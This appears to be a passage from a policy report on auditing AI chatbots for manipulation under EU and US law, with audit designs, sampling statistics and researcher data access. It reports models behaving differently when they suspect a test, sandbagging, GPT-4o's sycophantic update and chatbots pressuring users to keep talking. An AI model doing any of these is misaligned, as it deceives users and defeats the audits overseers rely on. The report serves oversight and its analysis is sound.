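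As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI must now assess harmful manipulation and define risk tiers for it in the framework it gives the AI Office, regardless of what it tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set capability thresholds for weapons and for AI that carries out AI research, but none for persuasion. The system cards that the company published with new models described tests for two related behaviours, deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Such tests can detect manipulation that nobody requested, which Google's threshold could miss. They don't measure how many people would change their minds if someone told the model to manipulate them.

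Of the three approaches, Google's comes closest to what the Code requires. It is also the only one in which a manipulation test could, at least on paper, lead directly to stronger safeguards. However, Google has not published a number for its threshold, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to it.

### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. This ban has applied since February 2025 and doesn't depend on computation or the number of users. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It also covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system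 causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator must show that people's behaviour was distorted, but not that anyone intended it. The other conditions are still demanding. For example, a man with little money might try to cancel a companion app, and the chatbot might falsely tell him that it will be deleted and will suffer. If he therefore keeps paying and falls into debt, the regulator would need evidence that the lie changed his decision and that such debt was a likely and significant harm. A voter who changes sides because of an invented statistic is a harder case, since it is unclear what significant harm the voter has suffered.

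Under Article 55, the Commission could act without identifying a victim if it showed that a developer had failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly. The duty to assess is therefore easier to enforce early, while the ban on manipulation applies to small companies that have no such duty. Breaking the ban also carries higher fines, of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. Two more bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, bringing the total to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

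The 2026 amendments also changed who enforces the ban. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and all systems that are part of a designated service. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. National authorities usually remain responsible for a small companion app built on another company's model, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, according to 高.

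For the systems the AI Office supervises, lawmakers copied into the AI Act much of the procedure the Commission uses to enforce the DSA. The Office can inspect premises, issue preliminary findings, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties. It may also appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance. However, lawmakers did not copy the annual audit that the DSA requires of every designated service.

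### The two laws compared

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act duties for models, with the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A designated service, including its design, algorithms and advertising | A model and its foreseeable uses |
| Timing | Every year, and before features with a critical impact | Before release, with lighter tests throughout and later updates |
| Evidence | The company's risk assessment, internal data and any tests by the auditor | Scenarios, model evaluations and monitoring after release |
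| Outside check | Yearly independent audit, and vetted researchers | Outside evaluators, with exemptions, and possible tests by the Commission |
| Publication | Risk assessment, audit report and company's reply, with confidential parts removed | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Assessments under the AI Act can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it. If a new model is exceptionally good at deceiving voters, its developer should find out before release and add safeguards that also protect people who encounter the model in other companies' products. The DSA would not cover a campaign that used the model to write emails to voters.

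The DSA is better suited to harm that comes from the product rather than the model. A chatbot might send a notification whenever a lonely user has been away for a day, or show an advertisement for loans after a conversation about debt. An evaluation of the model alone would find neither problem, because the developer adds these features later. The DSA also covers products that run on older models, which may never have been classified as having "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

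The safety chapter's drafters would narrow the AI Act's coverage further. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and urged the Commission to apply its duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This limit makes sense for help with biological weapons, if only the strongest models can provide it, but less sense for manipulation, since a small open model can match a much larger one with some help, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed.

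A product can also fall outside both laws' duties to assess risk. If a companion app has 300,000 users and runs on a model below the computation threshold, neither the app's owner nor the model's developer normally has to assess it for manipulation. The ban in Article 5 still applies, but a regulator would probably learn of a breach only from a complaint.

Recital 32 of the 2026 amendments calls the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for examining a chatbot inside a designated service, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The DSA audit of ChatGPT therefore carries more weight than its auditor may expect. If the auditor declines to reach a conclusion on systemic risks, as several auditors did for social networks, the AI Office will have little to start from.

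The recital also bars regulators from using information obtained under one law to enforce the other unless the company agrees. Suppose OpenAI's confidential DSA documents showed that ChatGPT often discouraged users from ending a conversation. The AI Office could not use those documents in a case under Article 5 without OpenAI's consent. It could still read the published audit report and request the same information under the AI Act, but if the relevant passage had been cut from the public version, the Office might not know what to ask for.

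## What an independent audit of a model's manipulation risk would require

The DSA audit of ChatGPT will examine the service, and the AI Act does not require a yearly audit of the underlying model. American lawmakers have gone further towards auditing AI developers, though mainly for dangers other than manipulation. Their plans repeat several features that weakened the EU's platform audits.

### American plans for auditing developers

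In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty from 2028 to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Each company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

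The Illinois law largely leaves out manipulation. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The crimes include theft by false pretence, so the law might cover an AI agent that defrauded thousands of pensioners if the losses were large enough and counted as one incident, but it would not cover a chatbot that misled a million voters.

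The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, has a very similar definition. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Under the bill, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The very largest would also need a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

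The White House Accord will produce auditors sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire one auditor each by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some may hire an auditor before they have written the standards. A good auditor could use that month to ask for stricter standards, but an auditor that helps write them will find it awkward to criticise them later.

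*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed audit design. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off | Possible now |
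| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also test logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. The audits they propose would cover manipulation better than the American laws do, because their scope includes addiction to AI, and AAL-1 auditors would test for manipulative capabilities. Several of the writers work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

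These levels also imply that a few weeks of testing ChatGPT through an API would not justify the audit opinion that the DSA requires. A DSA auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which in other industries means more confidence than limited assurance.

### Paying and replacing the auditor

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and X replaced a critical auditor with a firm that then didn't test X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties. Both problems would very likely recur with AI developers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose and pay the auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither audit provision stops the developer from switching auditors the following year.

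Auditors could face even more pressure than they do with platforms, because there are so few potential clients. An auditor with five equally large clients risks losing a fifth of its income if it upsets one of them.

A regulator could instead assign auditors from a list, pay them from a levy on developers and appoint them for three years, with early dismissal only if the regulator agrees. Developers would pay roughly what they pay now, plus the cost of an office to run the scheme. The larger drawback is that a developer might be stuck for three years with an auditor that doesn't understand its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest milder safeguards, including standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company to be explored urgently.

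The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill is about who may become an auditor. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, and Reuters reported on it the same day in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department, and developers could pay them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

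There is a case for making it easy to become an auditor. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify even under the Illinois rules, since accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. Licensing could make the shortage worse. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would not need a verification organisation until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. Licensing also lets the government decide who may inspect an AI company, a power that a hostile administration could abuse.

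Bullock's prediction is still convincing, because registration without standards gives a developer no reason to prefer a demanding auditor. A better answer to the shortage would be provisional licences with clear grounds for losing them. A June 2026 draft published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a FRONTIER Act sponsor, listed material failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance as grounds. The drawback would be fewer auditors at first and probably higher fees.

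Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. According to Hashim, the company also suggested that later policy proposals would address some other criticisms. Either federal bill would override Illinois's audit rule, so the standard Congress chooses for auditors could soon be the only one in the country.

### Criteria, missing conclusions and light testing

Platform auditors often judged companies by the companies' own benchmarks. The same would happen in Illinois, where auditors would mostly check whether a developer has written a framework and followed it, so a developer that promises little would pass easily. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would apply an outside standard. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this standard as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic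 risk. It would be hard to use for manipulation, because nobody knows how to weigh a model's useful answers against the harm of deceiving a voter.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures. For manipulation, it would help if a regulator first published common definitions and a minimum set of tests, so that two auditors could not pass the same behaviour under different names. But developers would soon train their models to do well on the published tests. Auditors would then have to keep writing new, secret tests, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

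Audit firms would probably issue disclaimers of opinion again in Europe as soon as the Commission investigated a developer, since the same firms would still fear being contradicted. A rule could forbid auditors from withholding a conclusion merely because of an investigation, and require them to publish their tests and results even when they have another good reason to withhold one. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of this remedy by requiring a verification organisation to report any material limit on its scope or access.

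Auditors who must commit themselves take on more legal risk and will charge more for it. The June draft would have protected them from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Such immunity lowers the legal risk of being candid, but also of being careless, so it should at least exclude auditors who skipped the required tests.

Light technical testing is the weakness that AI developers could most easily avoid. An auditor can send a model thousands of messages in an afternoon, whereas testing a recommender system requires accounts with believable histories. But the Illinois law requires the auditor to assess internal controls and describe its methods, not to send the model any messages, so an accounting firm could comply by reading documents.

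### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers a chatbot to the public in the EU and also sells other businesses access to the underlying model. An auditor wants to know whether the chatbot manipulates people who try to end a conversation. All the results below are invented.

1. **Claim.** The developer states in writing that, from March to August, the public chatbot used guilt, fear or falsehoods to keep a user talking in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. It also states that business customers can't make the model do this. The auditor refuses to audit a vaguer sentence, such as "we take manipulation seriously", because no result could contradict it.

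2. **Access.** The auditor receives every version of the model used in those six months, along with the system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its model and users don't see. It can switch the safety filters on and off. It also checks that the model it is testing is the one the public used. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the two models' outputs.

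3. **Attempt tests.** Another model plays a user who says goodbye, 1,000 times in each of three settings. The public chatbot pressures the user to stay in 2 of them, and the business version with an ordinary prompt in 3. With a prompt to "keep customers talking", the business version does so in 140.

4. **Human trial.** Adult volunteers chat about a hobby and may leave whenever they like. The auditor randomly assigns them to the public chatbot or to the version told to keep customers talking, and records how many stay after first saying goodbye. With the usual 80% power, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 people per group. At £4 each, the rate in the earlier persuasion example, they would cost about £8,700. The next day the auditor tells them about the prompt and asks whether they are glad they stayed.

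5. **Deployment records.** The auditor takes a random sample of 500,000 real conversations with the public chatbot. A classifier, meaning software that sorts text into categories, flags the suspicious ones, and trained people read them. They confirm no cases.

6. **Opinion.** The auditor gives a positive conclusion on the public chatbot and a negative one on the business version, with the figures for both. It doesn't average them into one grade.

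7. **Follow-up.** The developer adds a filter for business customers. Within three months the auditor repeats the 1,000 goodbyes with the new filter, instead of accepting a description of it, and publishes the old and new results together.

The business version shows why the auditor needs to test the model in more than one setting. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of generalising from the best-behaved product "portfolio blindness". If the auditor had tested only the public chatbot, its report would have misled readers about the developer, even though every number in it was correct.

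Most of the money for such an audit would go to specialists rather than volunteers, because someone has to write the tests, check the classifier and debate the results with the developer's engineers. The trial covers only one language and one kind of conversation, so the auditor should limit its conclusion to those.

### How many conversations to read

The fifth step relies on a piece of statistics known as the rule of three. If a chatbot manipulates users in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations include no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest *p* that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

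(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, the auditor needs about 300,000 conversations with no cases.

A few confirmed cases raise the requirement quickly.

| Confirmed cases | Conversations needed for an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 |
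|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

The auditor should fix the sample size in advance. If the auditor finds a case and keeps adding conversations until the result looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

These numbers are correct only if the auditor recognises every case. Nobody can read 300,000 conversations closely, so the auditor has to rely on a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier finds 60% of manipulative conversations, a clean result from 300,000 gives the same assurance as a perfect reading of 180,000. To match a perfect reading of 300,000, the auditor needs 300,000 ÷ 0.6 = 500,000 conversations, which is why the worked example used that number.

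The 60% is an estimate. Suppose the auditor tried the classifier on 50 conversations known to be manipulative and it found 30. The true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%, and at 46% the auditor would need about 650,000 conversations. The known examples may also be too obvious. If the auditor's staff wrote them, they probably contain the tricks the staff already had in mind, and the classifier will do worse on real ones.

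False alarms are another problem. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would flag about 500 in a sample of 500,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the sample would contain about five real cases, of which the classifier would find three. Reviewers would have to pick those three out of 503 flagged conversations. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 126 hours, which is manageable. But if the reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent conversations, they would report five cases that never happened and could fail a developer whose claim was true. At least two people should therefore judge each flagged conversation separately.

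A low average can also hide a high rate among the people most at risk. If users ask whom to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude, a random sample of 300,000 would include about 30 such conversations. Finding no manipulation in those 30 would rule out only rates above about 10%, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about voting advice. Finding none in a separate sample of 10,000 such conversations would lower that bound to about 0.03%.

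Emotional dependence needs another kind of sample, because the pattern may appear only across weeks of chats. The auditor could draw users at random and examine a month of each person's conversations. That would be much more intrusive, and the auditor would have to review about 3,000 users and find no cases to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. In 2025, during a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it thought the user was testing it. If that suspicion changes a model's answers, the rate of 2 in 1,000 from the attempt tests could be far too low.

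Deployment records offer some protection, because real users' conversations are not tests. If the chatbot almost never pressured simulated users but often pressured real ones, the auditor would have reason to doubt the simulation. The two rates can also differ simply because simulated users behave differently from people, as Google DeepMind found. The auditor could reduce that problem by building its tests from real conversations, with personal details changed, and checking whether the model can tell the tests from the originals more often than chance.

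There are no records to compare for a model that nobody has used yet. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to examine a model's internals when they investigate "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a test and so appears less capable than it is. For example, an auditor might look for internal signals that appear in tests but not in ordinary use, suppress them and see whether the model's answers change. These methods are still immature, so auditors who assess a model before release should state how far their conclusion depends on the assumption that the model did not recognise the tests.

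A developer could also cheat by giving the auditor a safer model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the two lower levels are less likely to catch deliberate fraud than honest mistakes. The auditor can make cheating harder by secretly opening ordinary customer accounts and repeating some tests through them.

### When an audit goes out of date

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

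In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in small-scale trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

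A yearly audit would probably have missed the whole episode. Even an AAL-1 audit, which takes weeks, would have lasted longer than the update. An auditor that relied on user satisfaction would also have passed the update, since satisfaction was part of the problem.

The DSA's "critical impact" rule might not have helped, because the company first judges whether a change needs an extra risk assessment. OpenAI evidently did not expect this update to cause trouble, and users saw the same product under the same name. Even if the rule had applied, it would have required only a new assessment by the company, not a new audit.

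Illinois law has a similar gap. Developers must publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but they set the criteria for what counts in their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would have a government official define substantial modification by regulation, which should at least give competing developers the same rule.

Measured changes in behaviour would be a better trigger for an audit than the developer's expectations. The developer could run a fixed set of automated tests on every update, including small ones. If the share of replies endorsing a user's bad idea rose from 5% to 10%, about 430 test conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the change. A rise above an agreed limit would delay the release and bring in the auditor. The main drawback is the delay, since some alarms would be false and some updates fix urgent faults. The developer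 should therefore be able to release a security fix first and have it audited afterwards.

Some changes to a model should trigger a new audit whatever the tests show, because the old tests may no longer measure the right thing. Examples include training on users' approval, giving a chatbot long-term memory, and opening it to children. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions stop being true. An auditor could therefore list its assumptions in the report, such as the system prompt and the kinds of training signal, so that readers would know which findings had lapsed.

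### Government evaluators or private auditors

Governments could do the testing themselves. An official evaluator has no client to lose, can have legal power to demand access, and can compare several developers' models using the same tests. The European Commission found serious faults in how AliExpress handled duties that the company's paid auditor had declined to judge.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and speed. Their doubt about capacity is fair in Europe, where the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. To keep private auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's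 accreditation.

Another reason for caution about official testing is that a government testing for political manipulation has to judge what a chatbot tells voters about the government itself, and it could label accurate criticism as manipulative. Few people would have this worry about a state laboratory deciding whether a model helps to make nerve gas. Private auditors can be politically biased too, but a developer or a critic can at least commission a second opinion.

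Private auditors could carry out the full audits, and the EU's AI Office could repeat one test from each, chosen only after the auditor had filed its report. An auditor that had tested carelessly would run a real risk of being caught. Drafters expected the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. With one audit per company each year, the AI Office would have to repeat about 5 to 15 tests a year, which even a small unit could manage.

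No one political party should decide which political answers count as manipulation. The auditor could have reviewers from rival parties label the same conversations independently, and publish how often they disagreed. The auditor could safely count an answer as manipulation if the reviewers agreed, for example, that a chatbot had invented a candidate's criminal record. If they split along party lines over a one-sided summary of a tax plan, the auditor should report the split and leave the summary out of the total.

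## How outside researchers could study private chatbot conversations

An auditor can demand users' conversations with ChatGPT if the audit requires them, but outside researchers have no such power. From January 2027 they can request data from OpenAI under Article 40, the Digital Services Act's rule on data access. Legislators wrote that rule for services where people publish things, and it fits private conversations poorly.

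### Posts and replies

If a video falsely claims that a candidate has a criminal record, a researcher who finds it can hear the claim, see the view count and look for copies. A chatbot that makes the same claim to 20,000 people may word it differently each time, in conversations that only those people and the company can see.

Asking the chatbot the same question doesn't recreate those conversations, because it generates a new reply each time. If the false claim appears in one out of 50 replies, a researcher who asks ten times will miss it about 82% of the time. The reply may also depend on what a user said earlier, perhaps weeks before.

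Privacy is a bigger obstacle to studying chatbot conversations than to studying posts. To judge whether a reply plays on someone's fears, a researcher has to know what the person disclosed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) found that most of the 300 users studied had revealed personal data to the chatbot by mid-2025.

AI companies publish their own reports on how people use chatbots, but they choose what to include. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports did not mention erotic content. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complains that no independent source can corroborate the companies' figures.

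### What Article 40 offers for ChatGPT

Researchers can request public data directly from OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine interpret this as a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That should include conversations users published through share links. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it shows.

Conversations that users share are useful to researchers but not typical. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million public conversations with chatbots, including 129,337 that users had shared by link. Politics came up in 3.9% of all the conversations, and people mostly wanted information or help with a text. But a user whom a chatbot had talked into a bad decision might not want to publish the transcript, or might not realise what had happened.

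It is less clear whether a reply anyone could get by asking counts as public data. OpenAI could argue that the reply doesn't exist until somebody asks. Researchers could answer that a search engine also assembles its results on request, and nobody would call those private. The researchers' argument seems stronger, at least for ChatGPT's search function. If it prevailed, OpenAI might have to let researchers send ChatGPT questions automatically, much as the Commission decided that X could not forbid researchers to scrape public posts.

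For non-public data, vetted researchers need approval from Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because ChatGPT is established in Ireland, according to Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules*. With the usual limit of 80 working days, a team that applied in early January 2027 could wait until about the end of April for a decision. It could request, for example:

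- aggregate logs, such as how often ChatGPT searches the web when someone asks about an election;
- citation patterns, meaning which sites it retrieves, which it cites and which of them users open;
- results of experiments, such as a test that gave some users a warmer version of the chatbot;
- advertising data, such as which conversations lead to an advertisement and how OpenAI selects the people who see it.

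Citation patterns are the safest choice for researchers because they concern search however the law is read. Vermeulen and Lemoine connect them to media pluralism, which was the subject of AlgorithmWatch's request about Google's AI Overviews.

Requests to study chats that don't use search are more likely to be refused. A vetted project must concern systemic risks from the designated service, so if only ChatGPT's search feature counts as that service, Coimisiún na Meán could refuse a study of how ChatGPT advises undecided voters. Research on emotional dependence would be especially vulnerable to refusal. Stan reports that Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said risks from the chatbot itself fall outside the Act's strongest obligations.

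A cautious research team could start by asking how many conversations include a web search, and how many continue for a long time after the last search. These figures describe the search function, so the request should be hard to refuse. They would also show how much ChatGPT use is left out if the rules are read narrowly to cover only search.

### Four ways to study conversations

| Method | What it can show | Whose privacy is at risk |
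|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | How a chatbot treats an invented user | Nobody's, if the details are invented |
| Donated conversations | How one person's use changes over time | Donors, and the people they write about |
| Analysis by the company | How common a pattern is among all users | Users, though outsiders see only totals |
| Secure access to records | How patterns in individual records relate to one another | Users, whose records outsiders can examine |

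**Scripted accounts.** *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used prepared prompts to test whether 42 chatbots leaked conversational context to third parties. Because the conversations were artificial, the researchers could publish the network traffic from every platform for others to check. The same approach suits tests of manipulation, since a researcher can change one detail, such as the user's age, and keep everything else the same. But it can't show how many real users encounter manipulation or how it affects them.

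Karnam and colleagues asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donate them. The researchers received 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, rising markedly after the release of GPT-4o. This is evidence that ChatGPT steered users more, but not necessarily that it manipulated them, because a suggestion can be as harmless as an offer to put the answer in a table.

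The donors were not typical users. They had to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and only four were 65 or older. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file containing names and email addresses, and promised to delete the donations within three years of finishing the project. But donors can consent only for themselves, and their conversations can also describe other people, such as a spouse they are divorcing.

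Selection bias is worse when donors pick individual transcripts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Replika and Character.AI. Only 145 remained after the researchers excluded very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Even so, researchers can use donated data to study plain chat and small companion apps because, unlike Article 40, the GDPR right to one's own data doesn't depend on how many users a service has or whether it searches the web.

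One option is for the company to analyze the conversations itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's internal analysis tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations. The tool has a model read the conversations and report general patterns, so no researcher sees the text. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs or values, or leads them to act in ways that don't fit their values. The most common severe form, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

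Neither donations nor test accounts could easily have measured such a rare pattern. But Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they mostly measured potential harm. The category is also broader than manipulation, since it includes people who asked Claude to script their romantic messages word for word, which may be unwise but was their choice. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to find them.

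Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot whose researchers included several Anthropic employees. The company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The contracts allowed the teams to publish unflattering results, but Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. This is an improvement on company reports, although Anthropic chose the partners and decided which outputs to share.

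The teams received only categories and percentages, so they could not check the model's judgments against the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will find one. Asking "how did the chatbot manipulate this user?" would make manipulation look common whether or not it was, so the question needs an option for "nothing notable". Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading categories.

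Summaries may not fully protect users either. A privacy team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify people from the pilot's data and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) describe an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's tool that recovered the medical history in up to 65% of invented patient conversations. They consider the Imperial audit too weak to rule out such an attack, but Anthropic considers the attack impractical.

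**Secure access to records.** No outside team has yet studied ChatGPT records under Article 40, because the duty to provide them hasn't started. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), gives an idea of what linked records make possible. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and used internal user codes to link the results to 4,076 survey replies. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small group of users, which an average over all users would have hidden, accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

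*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT also ran, with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

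Access to records also lets researchers choose their sample. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sampled up to 250 users per country from de-identified records of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, for a total of 54,841 users in 227 countries. A similar sample could include enough speakers of Maltese or Slovenian to check whether a chatbot treats them differently.

### A request about an election

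In a hypothetical case, a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT's choice of sources or its tone changed people's views during a national election. Halfway through the campaign, OpenAI gave some users an update a week before everyone else. The new version cited party websites more often and sounded more certain.

The team would request these fields for conversations about the election:

| Field | Purpose |
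|---|---|
| A random user code made for this project | Follow one person across several conversations |
| Country, language and day | Select likely voters and account for campaign news |
| Model version, and whether memory was on | Tell updated users from the rest |
| Sites retrieved, cited and opened | Measure sourcing |
| Scores for certainty and party slant | Measure tone and bias |
| Political views the user stated before and after the reply | Look for a change of opinion |

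To find 40,000 conversations about the election, OpenAI would have to search about 7.8 million if the American rates for Claude in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) applied to ChatGPT. Only about 780 of the 7.8 million would ask whom or what to vote for. The European figures for ChatGPT may differ, but OpenAI would still need a classifier to select the conversations. The team should also request a random sample of the conversations the classifier rejected, to check for relevant ones it missed.

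Political opinions get special protection under the GDPR, so the text should stay in a secure environment. The team could check the scores there against a few hundred conversations with names and places removed. It should export only rounded totals for large groups, because exact figures can reveal information about one person. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of a group of 100 people have low frustration and 29% have medium, so the one remaining person must have high frustration, even if the table omits that category.

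The best comparison group is people in the same country who asked about the election in the same week but didn't yet have the update, because they saw the same debates and scandals as those who did. Zu wanted to isolate the effect of the 2024 US presidential result, so comparing American users with users in other countries worked. American users expressed more opinions, and more extreme ones, after the result was announced, while users elsewhere did not. Here the aim is to isolate the effect of the update, so both groups need to have seen the same news.

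Suppose the team counts how many users say they support the governing party.

| Group | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Received the update early | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Still had the old version | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Support rose by 1 point in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the update might account for 0.4 points. With 10,000 different people behind each percentage, the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Most people never tell a chatbot their political views, and those who do may be unusually partisan. A survey before and after the update would be better, but Article 40 doesn't require OpenAI to run one. The team would have to recruit volunteers who agreed to let it link their answers to their records.

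If OpenAI had chosen the early group at random, a large enough study could show the effect of the update as a whole. If paying customers got it first, the difference might come from how they differ from other users. In either case, the team could not tell whether the sources or the tone had changed people's minds, because the update altered both.

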